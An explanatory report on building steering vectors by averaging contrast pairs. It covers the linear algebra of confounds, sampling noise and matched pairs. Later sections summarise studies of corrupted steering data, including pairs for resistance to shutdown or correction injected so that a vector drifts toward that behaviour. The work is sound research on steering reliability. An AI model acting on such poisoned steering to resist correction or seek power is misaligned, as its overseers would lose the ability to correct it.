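# Steering vectors averaged over non-minimal contrast pairs: reliability and confounds

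## What is a steering vector, and why do its contrast pairs differ in more than the behaviour?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it generates text, to make some behaviour more or less likely. The behaviour may be a mood, a topic, a habit such as flattering the user, or the refusal of dangerous requests. The method does not change the model's trained weights and needs little computing time. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports that producing one vector takes under five minutes on a single graphics processor.

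Researchers make most steering vectors by running a model on text that shows a behaviour and on text that does not, then subtracting one internal state from the other. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) describes this reliance on contrasting samples as a limitation of almost all current methods. The vector depends on everything that differs between the two sets of text, and for behaviours like refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a lot differs besides the behaviour.

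### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up for it. Each layer computes an output from the current list and adds it in, so the list at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Layers pass information to each other only through this stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a score for each possible next token.

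In this report, an activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. Small models use a few hundred numbers per token, and large ones can use tens of thousands. GPT-2-XL, which researchers used for much of the early steering work, uses 1,600. The numbers can serve as coordinates, so a GPT-2-XL activation is a point in 1,600-dimensional space, and the difference between two activations is an arrow with a direction and a length.

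Layers work by adding to the residual stream, so a researcher can add a vector too, and later layers will process the altered sum as they would any other. Elhage and colleagues point out that added information persists unless a later layer deletes it. Steering also requires the model to represent the behaviour as a direction, so that adding the same vector means roughly the same thing whatever the starting activation. This is the linear representation hypothesis. There is a fair amount of evidence for it with simple concepts, but nobody has shown that it holds for every behaviour.

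To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors, whatever their lengths. In many dimensions, random vectors are nearly always close to right angles. With 1,600 dimensions, their similarity is typically about 0.025 in either direction (one over the square root of 1,600), so a similarity of 0.3 between two steering vectors is far beyond chance. However, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) shows that raw activations lie well away from the origin, all in much the same direction. This shared offset alone makes them similar to each other before any subtraction.

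### From one pair to an average

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) traces steering by subtraction to image generators, where researchers had shifted internal states along a direction that corresponded to a smile. The paper's method for text, Activation Addition, uses a single pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". It pads the two to the same number of tokens, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at a chosen layer, multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result to the activations of a new prompt. At the best layer, a vector from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without the vector.

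But a single pair also captures every incidental difference between its two prompts. Panickssery and colleagues say the single-pair method does not work consistently across behaviours and is not robust to different prompts. Their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), instead averages over hundreds of pairs, which they argue reduces the noise.

1. Collect questions with two answer options, one of which shows the behaviour. Make two prompts from each question by appending the letter of one option or the other.
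2. Run the model on both prompts and record the activation at one layer, at the token of the answer letter.
3. Subtract the activation for the negative prompt from the activation for the positive prompt.
4. Average these differences over all the questions. The average is the steering vector.
5. Multiply the vector by a number that sets the strength. A negative number pushes away from the behaviour.
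6. While the model generates an answer to a new prompt, add the scaled vector at the same layer to the activation of every token after that prompt.

In symbols, with $N$ questions $p_i$, the positive answer $c_i^+$, the negative answer $c_i^-$ and the activation $a_L$ at layer $L$:

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[a_L(p_i,c_i^+)-a_L(p_i,c_i^-)\Big],\qquad h'_L=h_L+\alpha v$$

Here $h_L$ is the activation during generation and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by testing all of them; in Llama 2 7B Chat, a chat model from Meta, layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effect. They kept $\alpha$ small because larger values made the text worse. In the 13-billion-parameter version, adding the vector for corrigibility (here, consent to being modified) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer on 50 new questions from 0.57 to 0.83, and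 subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Steering had little effect on sycophancy, where the average was 0.63 without steering and 0.60 with the vector added.

The order of averaging and subtracting makes no difference to the result. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_L(p_i,c_i^+)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_L(p_i,c_i^-)$$

This second form, called the difference of means, does not depend on which positive prompt is paired with which negative one. A researcher can therefore apply it to two unpaired sets of text, even if they differ in size, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) defines the method for two sets in this way. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) warns that people also use the name loosely for Turner's single-pair method, which involves no mean, and for a method that uses the leading principal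 component of the differences (the axis along which they vary most) instead of their average.

The method has barely changed in three years. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, with 100 pairs per concept, on models that generate both text and images. Its pairs are also about as free of unrelated differences as such pairs get.

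### Minimal pairs, and behaviours that have none

One of those pairs is "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Zeng and colleagues asked a language model for 100 different subjects, dropped each into a fixed template with either word at the end, and recorded the activation at that last word. The two prompts make a minimal pair: they differ only in the feature of interest. Since the model processes text from left to right, the activations for "a chef is" are identical in both, and the whole difference sits in the final word. (Strictly speaking, "happy" and "sad" also differ in spelling and in how common they are, so the pair is minimal only for practical purposes.)

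They found image pairs harder to make than text pairs, because one word can express a concept such as peaceful or chaotic in a sentence, while in a picture the concept is spread over many objects. To get a happy and a sad version of the same image, they had an editing model alter a neutral picture in both directions, with instructions to keep the subject, pose, framing and background. They then checked every pair by eye.

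Refusal is harder to isolate than either of these. Suppose a model declines to write a message that would trick an old woman out of her bank password, and a researcher wants to know why it refused rather than complied. As with the chef, she needs a second prompt that is identical except that the model complies. But refusal is the model's response, not a word in the prompt, so she can only change it by changing the request. She might ask for a message that thanks the old woman for a birthday present. The model now complies, but the topic has changed from fraud to gifts, along with the tone and most of the wording.

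Contrast prompts can differ in more than the behaviour even when the edit between them is very short. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a neighbour?" differ by one word, and a chat model will normally answer the first and decline the second. But that word also changes the subject from computers to a person, violence and a crime, so the prompts differ in several features despite their nearly identical wording. Any edit that flips the model's response has to change something the model responds to, so the prompts will differ in that feature as well as in the behaviour.

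Contrast pairs that share a prompt still differ in more than the behaviour. A model that samples its words at random will refuse a borderline request on some runs and answer it on others, so a researcher can collect both refusals and compliant answers to the same prompt. But the activation at the end of the prompt is the same in both groups, so subtracting one from the other gives zero. The activations differ only once the answers diverge, and the answers differ in wording as well as in behaviour. Sycophancy is also hard to isolate, because the researcher must change the claim, the user's confidence or the instructions to make a model disagree with a mistaken user instead of agreeing.

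Researchers therefore compare populations instead of looking for a single counterfactual. They collect many requests that the model refuses and many that it answers, then subtract the average activation on the answered requests from the average on the refused ones. The resulting vector describes how activations differ on average between the two sets, rather than what would have to change for the model to answer a particular request. This difference can be computed for any two sets, but it depends on which requests they contain. If the refused requests are mostly about chemistry and the answered ones mostly about cooking, the vector will partly reflect that difference in topic. A confound is a feature other than the behaviour whose average value differs between the positive and negative sets. For refusal, the obvious candidate is the harmfulness of the request.

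### Four ways to build the two sets

The risk of confounds depends on how the researcher builds the sets. In the original CAA design, the two prompts in a pair share a question, and a different answer is appended to each. One question in its corrigibility data asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with option A to consent and option B to refuse. Both prompts contain the same question, options and formatting, and Panickssery and colleagues argue that this cancels the confounding variables.

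The two prompts in a multiple-choice contrast pair are identical up to the answer letter. If the corrigible answer were always A, the vector would also contain the difference between the tokens "A" and "B". Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore assign the letters at random, and do the same for "Yes" and "No". When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations, the points could always be separated by letter, but they separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way up the layers. Because the researcher writes the answer into the prompt, the activation also comes from a model processing a letter in a quiz, which is quite different from a model flattering someone in conversation. Using full answers instead of letters brings the prompts closer to ordinary text but lets the wording vary. *Fine-Grained Activation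 Steering* tries to limit this variation by choosing the most similar incorrect answer from a pool as the negative answer.

A second design asks the model the same question under two opposed instructions. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, built vectors for seven character traits this way, using 20 questions per trait. For sycophancy, one system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) tells the model to agree with users' opinions even at the expense of accuracy, and the opposed prompt tells it to be candid. They used five wordings of each instruction so that no single phrasing would dominate, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of the model's answers. This design has an advantage over the quiz format because the model produces the behaviour itself. However, nothing in the answer is held constant, so its length, vocabulary and politeness can all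 vary with the trait. Wu and Henriksson also discarded answers that a second model judged incoherent or too weak in the trait. This filter can remove one answer to a question and keep its partner, so the two sides may no longer contain exactly the same questions.

Where the activation is recorded also matters. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* uses about 50 pairs per behaviour and takes the activation at the final token of the prompt. Each pair uses the same prompt and template, with the behaviour expressed in one version and suppressed in the other. The model has not yet written an answer at that point, so the answer's length and style cannot directly affect the activation, although the model may already be representing what it is about to write.

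A steering vector can also be computed from two separate sets of text that don't share a question. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, did this for sentiment, using positive and negative sentences from a standard collection of film reviews. (They averaged features that a second network extracts from the activations, but the subtraction is the same.) They note that the procedure does not require both labels for the same prompt. This design doesn't match any feature item by item, so the two sets are alike only on average, and only because of how they were collected. Both sets here come from film reviews, so "being about films" should largely cancel out, but a difference in, say, sentence length between praise and complaint would remain.

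Many of the contrast pairs researchers use differ in more than the target behaviour. For example, one formality pair in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) sets "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" against "Text a friend about how the quarter went". Both prompts concern the business quarter, but the medium, the reader and the relationship between writer and reader change along with the formality, and a model probably represents those differences too.

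The remaining design needs no negative examples. Some behaviours, such as writing fantasy stories, have no natural opposite. For these, Jorgensen and colleagues proposed mean-centring, which averages the activations over examples of the behaviour and subtracts the average over a broad sample of training text. This removes the offset that all activations share. Without the subtraction, the five words in GPT-2-XL's vocabulary closest to the genre vector were the same for fantasy, science fiction and sport, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". With it, the words closest to the fantasy vector included "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

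Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, use a version of this for habits of reasoning, and describe it as a common heuristic for cases where matched counterfactuals are unavailable. One habit is backtracking, in which a model abandons its current approach to a problem and tries another. They generated 500 chains of reasoning, had GPT-4o label the passages that backtrack, averaged the activations there and subtracted the average over the full dataset. The dataset includes the backtracking passages, which sounds like a flaw but is harmless to the direction. If those passages make up a share $q$ of the corpus, with mean $m_+$ against $m_-$ for the rest, then

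$$m_+-\big[q\,m_++(1-q)\,m_-\big]=(1-q)(m_+-m_-)$$

and the vector is only shorter than the one from two separate sets.

This design controls for whatever is typical of the corpus as a whole, but anything typical of the behaviour's examples in particular stays in the vector. If models backtrack more on hard problems, for example, difficulty will stay in the vector too. Jorgensen and colleagues say they need to assume that the other content of the target texts scatters independently around zero and so averages away. This is plausible for the plot of one fantasy story or the name of its hero, but much less so for castles, forests and old-fashioned sentences, which appear in many of the stories.

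## Which differences between the two sets does averaging cancel?

Averaging cancels a feature that is equally common in the positive and negative sets, however strongly it affects the activations. A feature that is more common in one set stays in the vector, and collecting more examples of the same kind does not remove it. Jorgensen and colleagues' assumption that unrelated content averages away therefore holds only for features that are equally common in both sets.

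### A linear model of the two sets

Suppose that an activation is a sum of separate contributions, one for each feature of the text:

$$a=c+b\,v+\sum_k f_k\,u_k+\varepsilon$$

Here $c$ is the offset that all activations share. The number $b$ is 1 if the text shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and $v$ is the behaviour's own direction. Each $f_k$ is the value of some other feature, such as the topic, length or politeness of the text, and $u_k$ is the direction in which that feature moves the activation. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is random variation that averages zero in both sets. (From here on, $v$ is the direction the researcher wants and $s$ is the steering vector she gets.)

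Now average over each set and subtract. The offset $c$ appears in both averages and always cancels. The behaviour contributes $v$ to the positive average and nothing to the negative one, so it comes through whole. Each other feature contributes its average value times its direction, and only the difference between the two averages remains:

$$s=v+\sum_k \delta_k\,u_k+\big(\bar\varepsilon^{+}-\bar\varepsilon^{-}\big),\qquad \delta_k=\bar f_k^{\,+}-\bar f_k^{\,-}$$

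The number $\delta_k$ is the feature's imbalance. If every text in both sets is in English, the imbalance of "being in English" is zero and the feature drops out, even though a text's language probably strongly affects its activations. A feature also drops out if the model does not represent it, because then $u_k$ is zero. Every other feature contributes to the vector in proportion to its imbalance.

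Averaging over more examples reduces the noise. Let $\sigma^2$ be the total variance within each set, which is the variance of the activations around their average, summed over all dimensions. With $n$ independent examples in each set, the expected squared length of the noise in $s$ is $2\sigma^2/n$, so it shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The imbalance instead settles at the difference between the two populations the researcher is sampling from.

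All this assumes that a feature moves the activation by the same $u_k$ whatever else the text contains, which fails when features interact.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher compares requests that a model refuses with requests that it answers, and chemistry appears in 70% of the refused requests and 40% of the answered ones. Suppose also that $v$ has length 1 and the chemistry direction has length 3 and is orthogonal to $v$. The imbalance is 0.3, so chemistry adds a component of length $0.3\times 3=0.9$ to the steering vector. With unlimited data, the steering vector has length $\sqrt{1+0.81}\approx 1.35$ and cosine similarity $1/1.35\approx 0.74$ with $v$.

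With finite data there is noise too. Let the total variance be 100 in each set, so that the noise has an expected squared length of $200/n$. In thousands of dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to any fixed direction, which gives

$$\cos(s,v)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.81+200/n}}$$

Balancing the topic removes the 0.81. The table compares the balanced and unbalanced cases and gives the cosine between the unbalanced vector and the vector it would become with unlimited data.

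| Examples per set | Unbalanced: cosine with $v$ | Unbalanced: cosine with its own limit | Balanced: cosine with $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 250 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 2,500 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 25 examples per set, noise makes up most of the vector and balancing the topic hardly helps. At 2,500 examples, more data could raise the cosine by only about 0.02, while balancing the topic would raise it by more than 0.2. Using 250 balanced examples per set works as well as using any number of unbalanced ones.

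Many small imbalances can add up to a large confound. Twenty features at right angles to each other, each with a direction of length 1 and an imbalance of 0.2, add $20\times 0.04=0.8$ to the squared length, almost exactly as much as chemistry does here. None of the twenty would look alarming in a table of how often each feature occurs.

Adding the unbalanced vector at strength 1 moves the activation one unit along $v$, as a clean vector would, but also 0.9 units towards chemistry. If a researcher only measures how often the model refuses, the two vectors may look equally good.

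### Why matched pairs help

Many researchers build their data from pairs that share a question. This helps a great deal, but not because of the subtraction within each pair. Braun (2025) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that the difference of means is the same however the prompts are paired, though the pairing does affect some statistics about the data, such as how closely the individual differences agree with their average.

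Because both sets contain the same questions, any property of the question, such as its topic, length or language, has exactly the same average in both. With two separate random samples from the same population, the averages would match only approximately.

Shared questions also reduce the noise. If $\kappa$ measures how much the two activations in a pair vary together, the expected squared length of the noise from $N$ pairs falls from $2\sigma^2/N$ to $2(\sigma^2-\kappa)/N$. If 90 of the 100 units of variance in the example above come from the question and 10 from the answer, the noise falls from $200/N$ to $20/N$, and 25 pairs give as little noise as 250 unpaired examples per set.

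Both benefits remain however the pairs are reshuffled, but they are lost when one member of a pair is removed, which Wu and Henriksson's filter can do. Pairing also can't balance anything that changes along with the answer. In pairs with full written answers, if sycophantic answers tended to be longer, the vector would include that length difference, however carefully the researcher had matched the questions.

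### The behaviour as a treatment

Social scientists face a similar problem when they study how texts affect readers. A speech that attacks an opponent may also be shorter, angrier and on a different subject from one that doesn't, so comparing readers' reactions mixes the effects of all these features. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) argue that nearly all causal claims of this kind depend on a latent representation of the text, meaning features the researcher must infer from the words. They warn that estimating these features can lead to overfitting, or to an identification problem, where the cause of the effect cannot be determined from the data. These risks resemble the noise and the imbalance in the formula for $s$. Fong and Grimmer later called such features "latent treatments" in the title of a 2023 article (cited in *Causal Inference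 on Outcomes Learned from Text*, 2025).

For a steering vector, the treatment is the behaviour and the outcome is the activation. The difference of means equals the causal effect of the behaviour only if every other feature that affects the activation is balanced between the two sets. In a drug trial, random assignment balances the other factors on average. Tan and colleagues did the same on a small scale when they randomly assigned the letters A and B to the answers. But researchers cannot randomly assign refusal while keeping the request unchanged.

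When random assignment is impossible, a researcher can still adjust for a feature she has measured. In the chemistry example, she could weight each refused chemistry request by 0.71 and every other refused request by 1.67. Among the answered requests, she would weight the chemistry ones by 1.25 and the others by 0.83. Chemistry requests would then carry half the total weight in each set, which removes the imbalance.

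This adjustment makes the average somewhat noisier, because a few examples get more weight than the rest. The effective number of examples is $n$ divided by the average squared weight. That gives about 2,100 for the 2,500 refused requests and about 2,400 for the 2,500 answered ones. If chemistry came up in 99% of the refused requests and 1% of the answered ones, the effective number would be only about 100 for each set.

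At 100% and 0% the adjustment is impossible. Every refused request then contains the chemistry direction $u$ and no answered request does. Whatever weights $w_i$ and $w_j'$ the researcher chooses, as long as they sum to 1 within each set, she gets (leaving out the noise and the other features)

$$\sum_i w_i\,(c+v+u)-\sum_j w_j'\,c=v+u$$

The data determine the sum $v+u$ but not $v$ and $u$ separately. A strong refusal direction with no effect of chemistry would produce the same activations as a weak refusal direction with a large effect of chemistry. Separating them requires each value of the feature to occur in both sets, a condition statisticians call overlap. Lack of overlap is a known problem with text. *The Confounder Trap* (2026), a paper on causal inference with text, cites earlier work on apparent "overlap violations".

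Overlap could easily fail for refusal and harmfulness. If every refused request is harmful and every answered request is harmless, the vector contains both differences in full, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. The researcher would need exceptions, such as harmless requests that the model refuses or harmful ones that it answers. Weighting also gets harder with each feature she wants to balance, because weights that balance topic may unbalance length.

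### A case where the cancellation is exact

In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a set of prompts in which every unwanted feature cancels exactly. In one prompt, a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, which is the same length of time as from May 13 to a date the model has to supply. To answer July, the model must work out the gap between the first two months and add it to the third. The prompt never states the gap, so the model has to represent it as a relation between two words.

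They ran the model on all $12\times12\times12=1{,}728$ combinations of three months and kept everything else in the prompt fixed. They then split each activation into an overall mean, a term for each month alone, a term for each pair of months and a term for all three together.

The other terms cancel because the 144 prompts with a two-month gap and the 144 with a three-month gap are balanced in the same way. In both sets, each month appears 12 times in each of the three positions. Each combination of second and third month appears once in each set, and so does each combination of first and third month. The contributions of single months and of those pairs are therefore the same in both sets. The three-way term averages to zero over the third month. Arora and colleagues prove that the difference of means contains only the joint term for the first two months, which is where any representation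 of the gap must be. There is no sampling noise, because the grid contains every combination.

They repeated this with ten versions of the prompt that used different names, dates and words for the conference. These words took up the same number of tokens in every version, because a shift in position could have been another confound.

The resulting vectors work only at some depths. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, adding the difference between two gaps was most effective at moving the model's answer by the corresponding number of months at layers 15 to 17. This effect faded from about layer 18, where a vector for the answer itself began to work instead. Arora and colleagues found clear structure in the terms for the second and third months and for the third and first, yet removing either term hardly changed the model's accuracy. So even a perfectly balanced comparison can produce a direction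 that the model represents but does not use for the task.

The number of prompts this approach needs grows exponentially with the number of variables, and six variables with 12 values each would need almost three million. If features only add up, as in the linear model, a full grid is unnecessary, and each feature just needs to have the same average on both sides. But a researcher studying refusal or sycophancy has no complete list of features to balance, whereas Arora and colleagues wrote the template and knew everything that varied.

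### How many examples make a vector stable?

Braun tested how many pairs an averaged vector needs to stabilise, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour or attitude. The prompts used the CAA format that ends in an answer. For each dataset, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. He then drew 25 random subsets of each size, from 15 to 150 pairs, and measured the cosine similarity between each subset's vector and the reference. For most datasets, the similarity exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

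The lengths of the single differences explain why about a hundred pairs are enough. In the datasets where steering worked best, a single pair's difference was typically about twice as long as the average of all the differences. In the datasets where it worked worst, it was more than four times as long. If a typical difference is $r$ times as long as the average, the variance of the differences is about $r^2-1$ times the squared length of the vector, and the cosine between a vector from $n$ pairs and its limit is roughly

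$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(r^2-1)/n}}$$

With 10 pairs, this gives 0.88 for $r=2$ and 0.63 for $r=4$. With 100 pairs, it gives 0.99 and 0.93, in line with what Braun measured.

But the experiment measures stability, not correctness. The subsets come from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so any imbalance in those pairs affects both vectors. In the chemistry example, the unbalanced vector at 2,500 examples would pass this test easily because its cosine with its own limit is 0.98, even though its cosine with the behaviour's direction is only 0.73. The overlap between each subset and the reference (150 pairs are 30% of it) also makes the agreement look slightly better than it would against a fresh sample.

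Some of Braun's other vectors converged with far fewer pairs. He compared seven types of training prompt, built from three elements: a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. When the prompts had an instruction but no filled-in answer, a vector from 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector for most datasets. Braun attributes this to in-context learning: the model picks up the wanted behaviour from the prompt, which makes the differences between positive and negative prompts more consistent.

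The wording of the instructions could produce the same result. Braun wrote one encouraging and one discouraging instruction for each dataset. For interest in music, every positive prompt tells the model to respond as someone who deeply appreciates music, and every negative prompt tells it to respond as someone who finds music unimportant. Each instruction's wording therefore appears on only one side, so the overlap condition fails for it. This constant difference adds to the vector's length without adding variance, so the vector stabilizes with fewer pairs.

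This effect can be large. With the numbers from the chemistry example, suppose a feature with a direction of length 3 occurs in every positive and no negative. The vector from 10 examples per set then has a cosine of about 0.58 with its limit, compared with 0.22 for a balanced vector, but that limit has a cosine of only 0.32 with $v$. Fast convergence can therefore come from a severe confound as well as from a clearly represented behaviour. Wu and Henriksson's five wordings per instruction reduce this risk, although anything all five share stays in the vector.

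### Seven vectors for one behaviour

The vectors that settled fastest did not steer better. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed a vector from 250 training samples for each prompt type and dataset, and tested it on 500 other samples. They measured the change in the logit difference, the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its raw score for the other answer. Every prompt type raised the logit difference on average across datasets, and none clearly outperformed the rest. Datasets that were easy to steer with one prompt type tended to be easy to steer with the others.

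Vectors for the same behaviour often differed greatly between prompt types, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. The highest similarities, 0.61 and above, came from prompts that were nearly alike, such as two that both had a filled-in answer and five examples but differed in whether they included an instruction. The lowest, 0.07, is slightly above chance, because unrelated directions in Llama 2 7B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.016.

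Noise can't explain why different prompt types give different vectors. With 200 to 500 samples, repeated vectors from the same prompt type had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other.

The disagreement limits how accurate the two vectors can both be. Their cosine of 0.07 means they are 86 degrees apart, so any direction is at least 43 degrees from one of them. If the behaviour has a single true direction at that layer, at least one of the two vectors has a cosine of 0.73 or less with it.

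Braun offers a different explanation for part of the gap. When the prompt already includes the answer, the activation comes from the answer token, where the model is about to produce whatever follows. When it doesn't, the activation comes from the point where the model is about to select an answer. These are different computations, and the behaviour may have a different direction in each. He concludes that the prompt types give alternative linear approximations to a behaviour that the model represents nonlinearly, and that how well steering works depends mainly on that representation and much less on the prompts.

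The linear model also fits these results. Under that model, each vector would contain all of $v$ plus the confounds of its own prompt format, so the vectors would point in different directions but shift activations equally far along $v$. Braun's data are consistent with both explanations because his test measures only the intended behaviour. He also tested only one model, and all the test questions used the plain multiple-choice format, which he notes may have favoured vectors from similar prompts.

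### What happens when some of the pairs are wrong?

In real datasets, some pairs have the wrong label and others have little to do with the behaviour. The same algebra shows what this does to the vector. Suppose someone picks a share $p$ of the pairs at random and swaps the positive and negative prompts in each. If the original averages are $m_+$ and $m_-$, the new positive set has an expected average of $(1-p)m_++p\,m_-$ and the new negative set has $(1-p)m_-+p\,m_+$. Subtracting gives

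$$(1-p)m_++p\,m_--(1-p)m_--p\,m_+=(1-2p)(m_+-m_-)$$

If a random fraction $p$ of the pairs is swapped, the expected vector is multiplied by $1-2p$. At 30% swapped pairs it keeps its direction but has 40% of its original length, at 50% it vanishes, and beyond that it reverses. The noise doesn't shrink with it, so the direction of the vector actually computed becomes less certain as $p$ approaches one half. If the swaps aren't random, for example because a labeller makes mistakes mostly on chemistry questions, the mislabelled pairs subtract their own average difference from the vector, which changes its direction as well as its length.

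If a fraction $p$ of the pairs is replaced with unrelated text that is alike on both sides, the replacements contribute nothing on average, so they only shorten the vector to $(1-p)s$. If the replacements are pairs for a different behaviour, whose own steering vector is $t$, the result is $(1-p)s+p\,t$. The table gives the expected results for 30% bad pairs. For the last row, $t$ is assumed to be as long as $s$ and to have a cosine of −0.67 with it.

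| Bad pairs | Expected vector | Length along $s$ | Cosine with $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text on both sides | $(1-p)s$ | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Positive and negative swapped | $(1-2p)s$ | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Pairs for a behaviour that points largely the other way | $(1-p)s+p\,t$ | 0.50 | 0.91 |

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested all three kinds of corruption on six behaviours, including power-seeking and resistance to shutdown, in three open models with three to seven billion parameters. They used 800 training pairs and 200 test questions for each behaviour and ran each experiment three times. They chose the steering strength with clean data and kept it fixed.

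Steering mostly withstood corruption of 10 to 20% of the pairs, but could deteriorate sharply beyond that. Strings of random characters shortened the vector but left its direction almost unchanged, usually with little effect on the behaviour. Swapped pairs also changed the direction very little, but they shortened the vector much more and clearly weakened steering when many pairs were swapped. Both results fit the table. Anderson and colleagues point out that adjusting the steering strength could offset almost all of the effect of swapped pairs. By the formula, if 30% of the pairs were swapped, the vector would need to be multiplied by 2.5.

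Pairs for another behaviour caused a different kind of damage by turning the vector towards that behaviour. When Anderson and colleagues mixed pairs about resisting correction into data about cooperating with other AIs, the vector for Llama 3.2 3B became worse at promoting cooperation and better at promoting resistance to correction. In the two larger models, the same mixture weakened the intended behaviour but did not strengthen the injected one. When the two behaviours already had similar vectors, the effects were smaller, and the injected pairs sometimes improved steering towards the intended behaviour. Anderson and colleagues warn that an injected behaviour may go unnoticed because the intended behaviour changes so little. A confound may go unnoticed for the same reason, since it also adds an unwanted direction to the vector.

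Repeating some of these experiments with about ten times as many training pairs made the results vary less from run to run, but the effect of the corruption stayed much the same. The linear model predicts this, because extra data reduces the noise without changing the share of bad pairs.

Anderson and colleagues also tried replacing the ordinary average with robust means, which are designed to limit the influence of unusual data points. The best, by Lee and Valiant, uses the ordinary average to find the central part of the data, then averages again, giving points outside that part less weight the further away they are. With up to 30% random text, its results were indistinguishable from those of the clean pairs alone. It also restored much of the length that swapped pairs had removed, and it usually reduced the effect of an injected behaviour that pointed the other way. Three other robust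 methods did little better than the ordinary average.

With a robust mean, the order of averaging and subtracting matters. Anderson and colleagues found that taking the robust mean of the paired differences generally removed less of the corruption than taking the difference between two robust means.

Lee and Valiant's method failed when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. In one case, power-seeking pairs were mixed into wealth-seeking data, and the method treated the genuine pairs as outliers and moved the vector closer to power-seeking. Such methods are likely to have even more trouble with an ordinary confound. In the chemistry example, 70% of the refused requests are about chemistry, so they are typical of their set, and a method that gives less weight to unusual points has no basis for discounting them.

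## What besides the behaviour has been found in averaged vectors?

Researchers have planted an unrelated topic in the training data and shown that an averaged vector can carry it. There is also good evidence that vectors computed from harmful and harmless requests combine the harmfulness of a request with the decision to refuse it, which models represent separately. For corrigibility and emotion vectors, researchers have named possible confounds but haven't demonstrated them.

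### A planted topic

A confound in a steering vector is hard to prove when nobody knows what the vector would look like without it. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) therefore added a confound they could measure. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering can bring a concept, such as fishing or islands, into a model's answers. They clustered activations to sort the instructions into five topics, then built two datasets of the same size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

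For each concept, they averaged the activations over its examples and subtracted the mean of all the concepts' averages. This grand-mean-centred vector is a difference of means with a broad baseline in place of a single negative set. They also tested a version from which they had deleted the planted topic. If $u$ is the topic's direction, with length 1, the deletion is

$$s'=s-(s\cdot u)\,u$$

A third vector came from the paper's own method, contrastive covariance steering, which keeps only the directions in which the target concept varies more than the other concepts.

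A judge model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any one rating is low.

| Vector | Score, natural mix | Score, skewed data | Cosine with the topic, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand-mean-centred | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Grand-mean-centred, topic deleted | not given | 0.583 | 0 |
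| Contrastive covariance steering | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |

(The 0.62 follows from the statement that the method kept 88% of its score on balanced data.)

The skewed data cut the grand-mean-centred vector's score by 46% because the vector's cosine with the topic direction was 0.849. Xenos and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 before multiplying it by the steering strength. At that length, this vector has a component of 0.849 along the topic direction and only $\sqrt{1-0.849^2}\approx0.53$ in all other directions combined, so steering moved the activations mostly towards the topic. This confound is worse than the one in the earlier chemistry example, where the vector's cosine with the chemistry direction was $0.9/1.35\approx0.67$.

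The deletion is the most informative step. Removing the single topic direction raised the score from 0.306 to 0.583, slightly above the score with the natural mix. The topic component must therefore account for nearly all of the loss, even though less varied training examples might also lower the score of a vector from skewed data. The combined score doesn't show whether the answers had drifted to the planted topic, left out the concept or become hard to read.

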